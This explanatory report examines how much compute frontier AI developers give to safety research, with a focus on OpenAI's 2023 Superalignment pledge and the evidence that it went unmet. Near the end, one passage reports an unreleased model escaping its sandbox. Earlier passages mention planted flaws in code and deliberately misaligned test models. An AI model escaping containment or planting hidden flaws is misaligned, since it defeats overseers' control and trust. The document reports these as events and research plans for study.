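# How much of their compute and money frontier AI developers give to safety research

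## What a safety share measures

A safety share is the fraction of a stated total, such as all of a frontier developer's compute, that goes to safety research. Frontier developers are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Compute is the computing power used to train, study and run AI models, and analysts measure it in chip-hours, arithmetic operations or dollars. Safety research is work to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes alignment research, which is work to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

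The totals are large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) how much compute five frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs just under 1 million and SpaceXAI about 615,000. These numbers are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million for the whole of 2023. At the 2026 rate, one percent of Anthropic's spending would be almost $400 million a year.

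### Where the compute goes

AI developers use much of their compute to run trained models for customers (inference). Most of the rest goes to R&D, which covers experiments, data generation and training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024.

Developers use R&D compute for safety research, for capability research, which aims to make AI systems more able, and for final training runs, which produce the models they release. They also run their own models internally, for instance as coding agents or to test a new system, and this internal inference can support either kind of research.

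Compute also goes to safeguards, which are systems that run alongside a model to detect or block misuse or dangerous actions, such as a classifier that screens customers' requests. Finally, some chips sit idle at any given moment because they are spares, something has failed, or a new rack is not yet running.

In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data (training material that AI models generate), basic research and other R&D work.

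Denain and Wu then checked whether OpenAI was unusual. Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million between the fourth quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and an estimated 22.6% of that went to final training runs. Z.ai spent $216 million between mid-2024 and mid-2025, with 12.3% going to final runs. MiniMax's higher figure depends heavily on a single model, Hailuo 02, whose training cost is very uncertain. Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's figure falls to about 12%.

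The OpenAI estimate is also uncertain. Epoch AI based it on press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of that year. The reports put training compute at $3 billion and research compute at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years." Epoch assumed two years, which makes research compute $2 billion for 2024 and total R&D compute $5 billion. GPT-4.5 was the largest item in the estimate for final runs. Epoch assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, so most of the 9.6% depends on assumptions about one model. Even so, final runs would have to cost five times the estimate to reach half of OpenAI's R&D compute spending.

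None of these breakdowns separates safety research from the rest of R&D, so OpenAI's safety experiments are somewhere in the other 90.4%. The figures suggest that when a safety team asks for more chips, it is competing mostly with other experiments and less with the well-known training runs.

### Why people ask

People read the safety share as a sign of a company's priorities. Any developer can say that safety matters, but chips are scarce, and a chip running a safety experiment cannot serve a customer or test a better training method at the same time. OpenAI invited this scrutiny when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date to alignment work in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Anthropic has since published a snapshot of its own compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help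 monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports the company's argument that compute allocation shows where developers focus their efforts and how this changes over time. Anthropic also regards compute as one of the easiest inputs to AI research for outsiders to verify.

Others treat the share as a measure of neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives relative to its importance. They reason that researchers tend to run their most promising experiments first. If a field has had little compute, many good experiments probably remain to be run, and an extra dollar should do a lot of good, more than it would in a field that has had plenty.

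A low safety share doesn't necessarily mean that safety research is neglected. The share compares safety research with everything else a company does, whereas neglectedness depends on how much safety research has relative to what it needs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, so 6% of the later total would roughly equal all the compute the company had at the earlier date. A 6% share could therefore reflect low priority within the company and still be a great deal of compute.

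### One company, several shares

The safety share is the compute used for safety research divided by a total chosen for comparison. Both figures involve judgment.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of how a developer might report its compute under a system of outside audits. Dean and Larsen work at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. The company in the example is invented, and its numbers are illustrative.

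In the example, capability R&D takes 64% of all compute and non-capability R&D takes 4%. Safeguard classifiers take another 4%. Serving customers takes 21%, including 2% whose outputs later feed back into training, and the remaining 7% is idle. On the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean equate non-capability R&D with safety research. If we accept that for the moment, the company's safety share depends on the following choices:

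| What counts as safety | What counts as the total | Fraction | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-capability R&D | All compute | 4/100 | 4% |
| Non-capability R&D | All compute except idle chips | 4/93 | 4.3% |
| Non-capability R&D | R&D compute | 4/68 | 5.9% |
| Non-capability R&D and safeguards | All compute | 8/100 | 8% |
| Non-capability R&D and safeguards | R&D compute and safeguards | 8/72 | 11.1% |

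The last figure is nearly three times the first, although every row describes the same chips doing the same work. A critic could report that this company gives 4% of its compute to safety, its press office could report 8%, and both would be accurate.

### What counts as safety

Whether safeguards belong in the numerator depends on what the share is meant to show. Safeguards reduce harm and use chips that could otherwise earn revenue, but the compute they need tends to rise with customer traffic. If a company's traffic doubled, its safeguards might use twice as much compute without anyone learning anything new about how to make the next model safe. If the share is meant to show research priorities, it makes more sense to leave safeguards out and report them separately.

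Mixed-purpose work, which improves both safety and capability, is harder to classify. If a team finds a way to make a model follow instructions more faithfully, the model may be less likely to do something its developer did not intend, and it is also a better product. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that most research will probably be mixed in this way.

Dean and Larsen count compute as capability compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026) take a similar approach in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* They would rather label harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. Both rules are meant to support pacing, the deliberate delay of more capable AI. Strictness is sensible for that purpose because companies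 would have a motive to relabel their work.

A safety share is less suitable for measuring how much a company does for safety. If a tenth of the invented company's capability R&D also served safety, that work would use 6.4% of all compute. Counting it as safety would raise the safety share of R&D compute from 5.9% to 15.3% (10.4/68). This labeling decision changes the share more than any of the choices in the table.

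The strict rule can also count work that has nothing to do with safety. Westover and Sheffield's non-capability category can include narrow product development as well as narrow safety work, so a project to adapt an existing model for one kind of customer might qualify. Because the category also leaves out safety work that has side benefits, "non-capability R&D" is an imperfect stand-in for safety research.

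### What counts as the total

Safety research's share of R&D compute is usually the better measure of a company's research priorities, because it compares safety research with the other research the company could have done. Its share of all compute is a better measure of the company's overall priorities, including how much it would give up in sales for safety research. The two shares can change differently over time.

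Safety research's share of total compute can fall even as its budget grows. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on inference, so R&D made up around 74% of the total. In 2025 R&D was closer to half. If safety research had, hypothetically, received 10% of R&D compute in both years, its share of all compute would have dropped from about 7.4% to about 5% because more people were using ChatGPT. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for OpenAI's R&D compute in 2025, so the safety budget would have grown from $500 million to roughly $900 million.

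A safety share also depends on whether the total is the AI lab's compute or its parent company's. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that use AI chips for many other purposes, such as choosing which ads to show. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, roughly three times what DeepMind is thought to have used. By these estimates, a safety team with 5% of DeepMind's compute would have had about 1.6% of Google's.

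OpenAI and Anthropic present a different difficulty, because cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon also run their models for customers. Anthropic pays for this compute and books the revenue. Before 2026, OpenAI left the computing costs to Microsoft and booked a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that including or excluding this compute can change a developer's total by around 10% to 25%. That would affect any comparison of the two companies' safety shares, even if both gave the same amount to safety research.

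The share also depends on the unit. Denain and Wu caution that their percentages describe spending, not the number of operations chips performed. Experiments waste more chip time than final training runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle while researchers decide what to try next. If safety experiments are as wasteful as other experiments, safety research would account for a smaller share of a company's chip operations than of its compute bill.

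The safety share also depends on the period measured. A final training run can occupy a large block of chips for months. A report covering only those months would probably show a lower safety share than one covering the whole year, even if the safety team's allocation never changed.

Another way to measure a safety share is to count researchers instead of compute. The two measures can differ because some safety research is theoretical and needs few chips, while other projects need a lot. OpenAI makes this point in its announcement of a $7.5 million grant for independent alignment research, where it says that frontier developers are in a unique position to do alignment work that requires frontier models and significant compute. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, ten of whom work on safety, and each of the ten uses half as much compute as a colleague in capability research. Safety would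 have 10% of the researchers but only 5.3% of the research compute (5/95). The gap would reflect the kind of work the team does and would not by itself show that anyone had turned down a request for chips.

Spending covers both staff and compute, so it is in principle the most complete measure, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to break down. Epoch AI sorts AI companies' expenses into R&D compute, other compute, staff and everything else, but it could not separate out even staff costs for Anthropic. Calculating a safety share of spending would also require splitting both staff and R&D compute costs into safety and other work.

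## What OpenAI promised in 2023

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a research team that would work on how to control superintelligence, a hypothetical kind of AI much smarter than humans. It pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured so far to this problem. OpenAI wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that nobody yet had a way to control it.

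Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. Their goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" within four years, by mid-2027. OpenAI called the goal incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success.

In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023), Leike said the team had about 20 people and was unlikely to exceed 100 within the four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) cites a post in which Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined.

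OpenAI described the Superalignment team's research as an addition to its work on aligning current products such as ChatGPT. Leike told Filan that this work had moved to other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people.

### The plan to automate alignment research

OpenAI aligned ChatGPT mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This works only if people can tell which answer is better. Leike expected the method to break down as models took on harder tasks. For instance, a person reviewing a large, complicated program might not notice a flaw the model had planted in it.

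The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher, an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human expert. OpenAI could then run it on a huge number of chips to work out how to align more capable systems.

The automated researcher would have to be trustworthy, so the team planned to work on that first. To train it, they would use AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and would study how models apply what they learn from tasks people can check to tasks people can't check. They would then search automatically for bad behavior and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. Finally, they would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether their methods detected the misalignment.

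This plan needed a lot of compute. Leike described the strategy to Filan as turning compute into alignment, because once an automated researcher worked, OpenAI could get more alignment research by adding chips, which is much faster than hiring people.

But the team did not need all of it immediately. Leike told Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, that none of the existing methods was ready to run at scale. He told Filan that he wanted to know within two years which techniques to use, and to have the automated researcher mostly finished within three. On that timetable, the team would probably have needed most of its compute in the final year or two.

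Filan also asked why OpenAI had chosen 20% rather than 5% or 80%. Leike said the number had to be large enough to show that the company was serious, but that a much larger one would have raised doubts about whether OpenAI could keep the promise and still train frontier models. He thought it plausible that the pledge exceeded all other investments in alignment combined.

### What the wording left open

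OpenAI stated the pledge twice in its announcement. In the introduction, it said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." In the main text, it said the compute was for superintelligence alignment and added a time frame: "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years."

"To date" suggests that OpenAI fixed the total on the day of the announcement. Leike told both interviewers that "secured" meant all the compute OpenAI had access to at the time plus all it had on order. That total was larger than the compute OpenAI was running in July 2023, but OpenAI published neither amount.

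The word order of the longer version also caused confusion. The South China Morning Post reported that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the compute "it has secured over the next four years," which sounds as if the total includes future purchases. OpenAI wrote "to date," which makes that reading hard to defend.

OpenAI also did not say which unit it was using to measure compute. It could have been counting chips, chip-hours, operations or dollars. The choice matters more over time because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a fixed annual dollar budget would buy 2.2 times as much computation after three years, while a fixed set of chips would provide the same amount as before.

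The schedule for providing the compute was unclear even inside OpenAI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a person familiar with the team's work, who said the company had never set clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The promise might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

OpenAI was unclear about who could use the compute. In the introduction, "this effort" seems to mean the new team's project, but in the main text OpenAI assigned the compute to a problem and said it expected many teams to contribute. Leike told Wiblin that the compute was for solving the problem and "not necessarily for this particular team." For example, Superalignment might develop a method, and another team might then use much of the compute to scale it up.

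OpenAI did not name an auditor or promise to report how much compute it had provided. It did say that solving the research problem would include convincing the machine learning and safety community of the solution, and Leike told Filan that the team would have to tell the public if it missed its goal.

### What the pledge was worth

The choice of schedule has a large effect on the numbers. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023, with nothing on order. There are at least three ways to read the pledge:

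- Reading A: OpenAI reserves 20 units for alignment throughout the four years.
- Reading B: OpenAI sets aside enough compute to run 20 units for one year and spreads it evenly over four years, so alignment has 5 units at any time.
- Reading C: OpenAI gives alignment 20% of whatever compute it has at the time.

If OpenAI's total compute grows fourfold each year, it rises from 100 units to about 317 (100 × 4^(10/12)) in the ten months to May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team. The table shows alignment's share of OpenAI's current compute under each reading.

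| Date | Total compute | A: 20 units throughout | B: 5 units at any time | C: 20% of current compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 100 units | 20% | 5% | 20% (20 units) |
| May 2024 | 317 units | 6.3% | 1.6% | 20% (63 units) |
| July 2025 | 1,600 units | 1.3% | 0.3% | 20% (320 units) |
| July 2027 | 25,600 units | 0.08% | 0.02% | 20% (5,120 units) |

Under reading C, alignment would get about 46 times as much compute over the full four years as under reading A, and 184 times as much as under reading B.

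The early share would be even smaller if OpenAI had planned to provide most of the compute in the final year. With 1 unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the fourth, alignment would have had about 0.3% of the company's compute in May 2024, and OpenAI could still have claimed to be on schedule.

The fourfold growth rate is an assumption, though it fits Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's compute grew roughly 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. Its estimates don't cover July 2023, but if OpenAI's compute was already growing at the same rate, it had the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s that month, and 20% would have been about 10,000. By the end of 2025, 10,000 H100s would have been 0.6% of OpenAI's compute.

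OpenAI's own figures show slower growth, but they measure electrical power. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, reports that the company had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. At that rate, alignment's share in May 2024 would have been 8% under reading A and 2% under reading B.

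Power figures understate the growth in computation because newer chips do more work per watt. They also aren't an independent check on Epoch AI's estimates, which use the same figures. Epoch got a broadly similar result for 2025 from press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending. The exact growth rate doesn't change the general conclusion, because reading A would leave alignment with more than 10% of OpenAI's compute in May 2024 only if compute had grown by less than about 2.3-fold a year.

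The chips on order could matter more. If OpenAI had ordered as much compute as it was already running, the pledge would have covered 20% of 200 units. Once those chips arrived, alignment would have received 40 units under reading A, or 12.6% of the May 2024 total, and 10 units under reading B, or 3.2%.

The wording and Leike's answers are evidence against reading C. Filan asked Leike whether OpenAI would keep roughly the same proportion as it acquired more compute. Leike said it depended, and that the team might need much less than the pledged amount or might need a lot more and "have to go back and ask for more." His answer suggests a fixed allocation, but neither the announcement nor Leike's answers make clear whether OpenAI meant to reserve 20 units throughout or spread them over four years.

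Leike did not think alignment's share of the company's compute was the right measure. A listener had asked Wiblin whether OpenAI might be increasing its investment in capabilities much faster than its investment in alignment. Leike replied that people should compare the pledge with other investments in alignment, and that it was a lot more than a threefold increase on what OpenAI had been investing. That comparison is a reasonable way to judge whether alignment researchers were better off than before, but it doesn't show whether investment in capabilities was growing faster.

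### How the pledge changed in the retelling

Many people shortened the pledge to "20% of OpenAI's compute," which turns a fixed amount into one that grows with the company. The headline of Kahn's article gives the pledge as "20% of its computing power," although the article specifies the computing resources available at the time. Quartz wrote of "20% of its computing power over the next four years." Five senators asked in a letter (U.S. Senate, 2024) whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of "its computing resources" to AI safety research. NDTV used the same phrase when it reported that OpenAI had told the senators it would keep the promise.

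Under the fourfold growth assumption, someone who knew only the short version would have expected alignment to have 63 units in May 2024. If OpenAI had reserved the full 20 units of reading A, it would still have seemed more than two-thirds short. The short version therefore makes the promise sound more generous than it was and makes it easier to accuse OpenAI of breaking it. Anyone assessing reports that OpenAI broke its pledge needs to know which version the critics had in mind.

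OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed the pledge in other ways when he restated it in a post of August 1, 2024, which Dataconomy (2024) reproduces. He described it as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" and presented this as what OpenAI had said in July 2023. But he left out that the pledge covered only compute secured by that date, and he replaced superintelligence alignment with safety efforts in general.

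The broader purpose makes the target easier to meet. Suppose OpenAI used 12 units of compute on the safety of ChatGPT and 8 on superintelligence alignment. It would have given 20 units to safety across the company, but would be 12 units short under reading A of the original pledge. In 2023 OpenAI described its safety work on current models as separate from the new team's work, so counting it would let the company meet part of the target with compute it was already using.

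Altman's version changed again in the press. He had given a minimum, but Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI* reported that the company would allocate "up to 20%" of its computing resources to safety, which is a maximum that a company could satisfy by allocating nothing.

OpenAI has also used the short version. ConductAtlas' *Superalignment Research Commitment*, an entry in a database that tracks company policies, preserves text from an OpenAI safety page from May 2026. On that page, OpenAI said it had established a Superalignment team and was "committing 20% of our compute" to the problem, though it had disbanded the team two years earlier. ConductAtlas points out that OpenAI did not say how it measures compute, what period the commitment covers, or how anyone could verify it.

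### Whether other developers have made similar pledges

No other frontier developer appears to have pledged a specific share of its compute to safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reviews earlier commitments and proposals, and the only developer's pledge it cites is OpenAI's. Its other example is a call by outside researchers for companies to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. In November, a post on the forum LessWrong, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), was still urging companies to make such a commitment.

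ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes a pledge of company shares, which does not reserve any compute for safety research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate of the compute it used for safety between July 13 and 20, 2026, but the company did not promise to maintain that share.

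## What insiders said about whether the promise was kept

OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever left the company that month, and Leike announced his resignation two days later. Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI then told the team's roughly 25 remaining members that it was moving them to other parts of the company. At least six other safety researchers, from various teams, had left OpenAI in the preceding months.

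Leike explained himself in posts on X on May 17, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had spent the past few months "sailing against the wind." He said the team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and the research was getting harder to do. In the posts that Kahn quotes, Leike gave no percentage and did not mention the 20% pledge. But he had co-led the team and made the complaint under his own name, so it is good evidence that the team was short of compute at least some of the time.

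### Fortune's six sources

Kahn's article, published four days after Leike's posts, draws on about half a dozen anonymous people familiar with the team's work. They all said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured as of July 2023. Kahn does not report how much the team did receive.

According to the sources, the team got its compute through OpenAI's regular quarterly budgets, with no separate allocation for the pledge. Researchers who start a project between budget meetings can ask for "flex" compute, which is capacity beyond their budget. The sources said OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

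The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments on using a less powerful AI model to control a more powerful one. But one source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute started. Five said it became harder after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and then rehired him after the staff rebelled. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, lost his board seat and never returned to work. His absence left the team without anyone influential enough to win arguments about compute. Another source said the problems had been there from the beginning.

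Both accounts could be true if the shortage existed from the start and later got worse. If it began only in November, the team may have suffered because of the fight over Altman. If it began earlier, OpenAI was withholding compute even while its chief scientist was there to ask for it.

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because some feared losing their jobs and others feared losing their shares in the company. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back vested equity if they criticized the company publicly. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its exit paperwork. NDTV later reported that OpenAI had promised the senators not to enforce non-disparagement agreements, with some exceptions.

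### The New Yorker's 1 to 2%

A more specific figure appeared two years later in a New Yorker investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told the reporters that it actually had between 1% and 2% of the company's compute, according to a passage quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI #16*.

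A researcher on the team also said most of this compute was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. If the 1% to 2% is a share of chips, the team's share of computing power was lower. For example, if a chip on the old cluster did a third as much work as OpenAI's average chip, a team with 2% of the chips, all on that cluster, would have had less than 0.7% of the company's computing power. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money. OpenAI disputes this, but in the passage thezvi quotes, the denial follows the hardware claim and does not address the 1% to 2%.

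Farrow and Marantz also report that when Leike complained to Murati about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If that is accurate, an executive who helped decide on the team's requests did not think OpenAI would keep the pledge.

According to the article, Altman had been talking in early 2023 about endowing a prize for alignment research, but over several meetings that spring he switched to arguing for a team inside OpenAI. Leike told the reporters that the effort was "a pretty effective retention tool." That means the promise helped OpenAI by giving safety researchers a reason to stay, whether or not the compute arrived.

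### What OpenAI has said

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X in May 2024. They thanked him and wrote that OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work to match the stakes of each new model, and called for rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop. Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put more emphasis on testing models in development and less on theoretical ways to make future models safe. In the parts he quotes, Altman and Brockman neither confirm nor deny that the team was short of compute. A change of approach might explain why OpenAI's leaders turned down requests from a team that worked on future models, but that would be a reason to drop the pledge and wouldn't suggest that OpenAI kept it.

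OpenAI addressed the 20% commitment directly that summer, when five U.S. senators sent a letter asking whether it would honor it. The senators asked OpenAI to describe the steps it had taken or would take if the answer was yes, or to give the percentage of its computing resources that it was dedicating to AI safety research if the answer was no.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered yes, so the senators' question about the actual percentage no longer applied. His letter described the pledge as at least 20% of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" by the previous July, which is closer to the original pledge than the senators' wording. The 2023 announcement had said four years, but NDTV reported that OpenAI promised the compute "over multiple years," and without an end date it is hard to say when the promise would be overdue.

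OpenAI's best defense is that Altman, in a post on August 1, 2024, applied the 20% to safety efforts across the whole company. If the pledge was never meant for one team, a compute shortage on that team does not prove that the company broke its promise. Leike himself had said in 2023 that the compute was not necessarily all for Superalignment.

This defense works under the original pledge only if other teams used a lot of compute on superintelligence alignment, and Kahn's sources described no such teams. It is stronger under Altman's broader version of the pledge, which also counts safety work on current products.

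A member of OpenAI's alignment team who posts as roon gave a more favorable account of the company's recent conduct, which thezvi also quotes. In response to the New Yorker article, roon wrote that the team still exists and is "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at the company. Roon said that when OpenAI dissolves a team, it is usually more because of the people than the work. Roon also said that the current team works on superintelligence about as much as Superalignment did, for instance by looking for deceptive behavior in models.

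The current team plausibly has more compute than OpenAI pledged in 2023, although the post is not a company statement and contains no numbers. The pledged amount was probably only about 0.6% of the company's compute by the end of 2025, and one of its research programs with the most compute would probably have more than that.

It is debatable whether this compute counts toward the original purpose. Thezvi considers most of the current work "mundane alignment," which improves today's systems in the hope that the methods will carry over to much more capable ones. Thezvi thinks this work is worth doing but is not a serious plan for aligning superintelligence, and has similar doubts about Superalignment's work.

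OpenAI has since made larger commitments of resources to safety. TIME reported that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources toward safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where OpenAI was running it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The next day, Constantin (2026) reported on the company's new monitoring in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*.

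That 20% is the extra compute needed to monitor AI systems, which is a safeguard, so it is unrelated to the 2023 pledge of compute for research. These changes also came more than two years after OpenAI disbanded Superalignment, so they aren't evidence of how much compute the team had.

### Testimony in Musk's lawsuit

Some of this history came up in court in the spring of 2026. Elon Musk, who cofounded OpenAI, had sued Altman, Brockman and the company, claiming that they had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich themselves. His lawyers were able to question witnesses under oath about OpenAI's safety work.

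Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that OpenAI became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products while she was there, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Her team studied the risks of AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI about as capable as a human. She said OpenAI would have difficulty achieving its mission without the kind of work that the Readiness and Superalignment teams did.

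A lawyer asked Campbell on cross-examination whether she understood that AI development requires massive amounts of compute. She agreed that commercial products need it but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission." In Piedmont Exedra's account, she gave no figure for the compute Superalignment received.

According to the same account, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve her team and disband Superalignment. Kahn's date of May 2024 for disbanding Superalignment is more reliable because he reported the decision within days.

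The trial was a poor setting for learning about the pledge. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers early on that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. When Musk's lawyer tried to bring up the New Yorker article while questioning Altman, she quickly stopped him, Tech Brew reported.

KTVU reported in *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* that Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory jury's verdict for OpenAI and dismissed Musk's claims. Those claims concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the company kept its compute pledge.

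### Which readings the accounts contradict

The New Yorker's figure is a share of "the company's compute," which could mean the compute OpenAI had at the time or the amount it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's compute grew fourfold a year, 100 units in July 2023 would have become 317 by May 2024, and 1% to 2% would be 1 to 2 units of the 2023 total or 3 to 6 units of the 2024 total.

The table compares these amounts with what each reading of the pledge required in May 2024. The last row shows the schedule in which OpenAI would provide 1 unit in each of the first three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

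| Reading of the pledge | Required in May 2024 | If the team had 1–2% of May 2024 compute | If the team had 1–2% of July 2023 compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 20 units throughout | 20 units | 16–32% of the requirement | 5–10% |
| B: 5 units at any time | 5 units | 63–127% | 20–40% |
| C: 20% of current compute | 63 units | 5–10% | 2–3% |
| Most compute in the final year | 1 unit | 3 to 6 times the requirement | 1 to 2 times |

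The reported figure contradicts readings A and C, whichever total the witnesses had in mind. Under reading A, the team had at most about a third of what OpenAI had promised, and under reading C the shortfall would be much larger. Kahn's sources also contradict both readings, since 20 units is the amount they said the team never came close to.

Reading B is harder to rule out. A team with 5 units of compute would have had 5% of the July 2023 total, which fits the statement that the team never got close to 20%. Those 5 units would also have been 1.6% of OpenAI's compute in May 2024, which is within the New Yorker's range.

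But OpenAI kept its promise under reading B only if we make favorable assumptions. If the 1% to 2% was the team's average share over its ten months, the team's compute averaged about 2 to 4 units, because the company was smaller for most of that time. Any chips on order in July 2023 would also have raised the requirement above 5 units.

The schedule that leaves most of the compute for the final year fits every reported number. It also fits Leike's plan, in which the team would first work out which methods were worth running at scale. If OpenAI was holding compute back for later, a small share in the first year would not have broken the promise.

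However, there are reasons to doubt that OpenAI was following this schedule or reading B. OpenAI was refusing the team's requests for more compute, so the low share was not simply due to the team being unready. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how the 20% would be calculated, which is odd if OpenAI had a schedule in mind.

Murati's reported remark is also hard to reconcile with the smaller readings of the pledge. Setting aside 1.6% of the company's compute, or less, would hardly have been unrealistic, so she must have understood the pledge to mean much more.

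In The New Yorker, Farrow and Marantz valued the pledge at potentially more than a billion dollars, which is also weak evidence for reading A. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, running reading A's roughly 10,000 H100s for four years would cost about $530 million to $1.05 billion. Reading B would cost a quarter of that, or about $130 million to $260 million. The evidence is weak because chips on order could raise both amounts.

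### How far to trust the accounts

Kahn had about six sources and the New Yorker had four. The team had only about 25 members, so some people may have spoken to both publications. Together, the articles could have from six to ten independent witnesses, and Leike may be one of them.

The later witnesses could also have read Kahn's article. One of his sources had mentioned "1% or 2%" a year as a possible interpretation of the pledge, and the New Yorker gives the same numbers as the team's actual share. That may be a coincidence, the source may have chosen the example because it resembled what the team was getting, or people may have remembered the numbers from the article.

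Nobody has published records that would settle the matter, such as the team's quarterly budgets or logs of the chips it used. The witnesses may have known their own team's compute well but had only a rough idea of the company's total. A researcher who underestimated OpenAI's total by half would report a share twice as large as the true one.

The refused requests show that the Superalignment team wanted more compute than it got. The percentages alone don't show this, since a small team with a share of 1% to 2% could have had all the compute it could use. The evidence from the refusals is limited because Kahn does not say how large the requests were or how often OpenAI turned down other teams. Capability researchers are presumably refused compute too when chips are scarce. But Superalignment's case was different because OpenAI had publicly promised it compute and, according to all of Kahn's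 sources, refused its requests while giving it far less than the promised amount.

Despite these gaps, the claim that the team was short of compute is well supported. Leike complained under his own name, Kahn's sources agreed that the team was far below 20%, and four people gave Farrow and Marantz a compatible figure two years later. The source who disagreed with the others thought only that the shortage had started earlier. OpenAI could have rebutted these accounts by publishing how much compute the team received, and it had an obvious opportunity when the senators asked.

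OpenAI therefore very probably broke the pledge as most people understood it, including the more modest reading that it would reserve a fifth of its July 2023 compute for alignment. It might have met a much weaker version, but there is little sign that it tried to.

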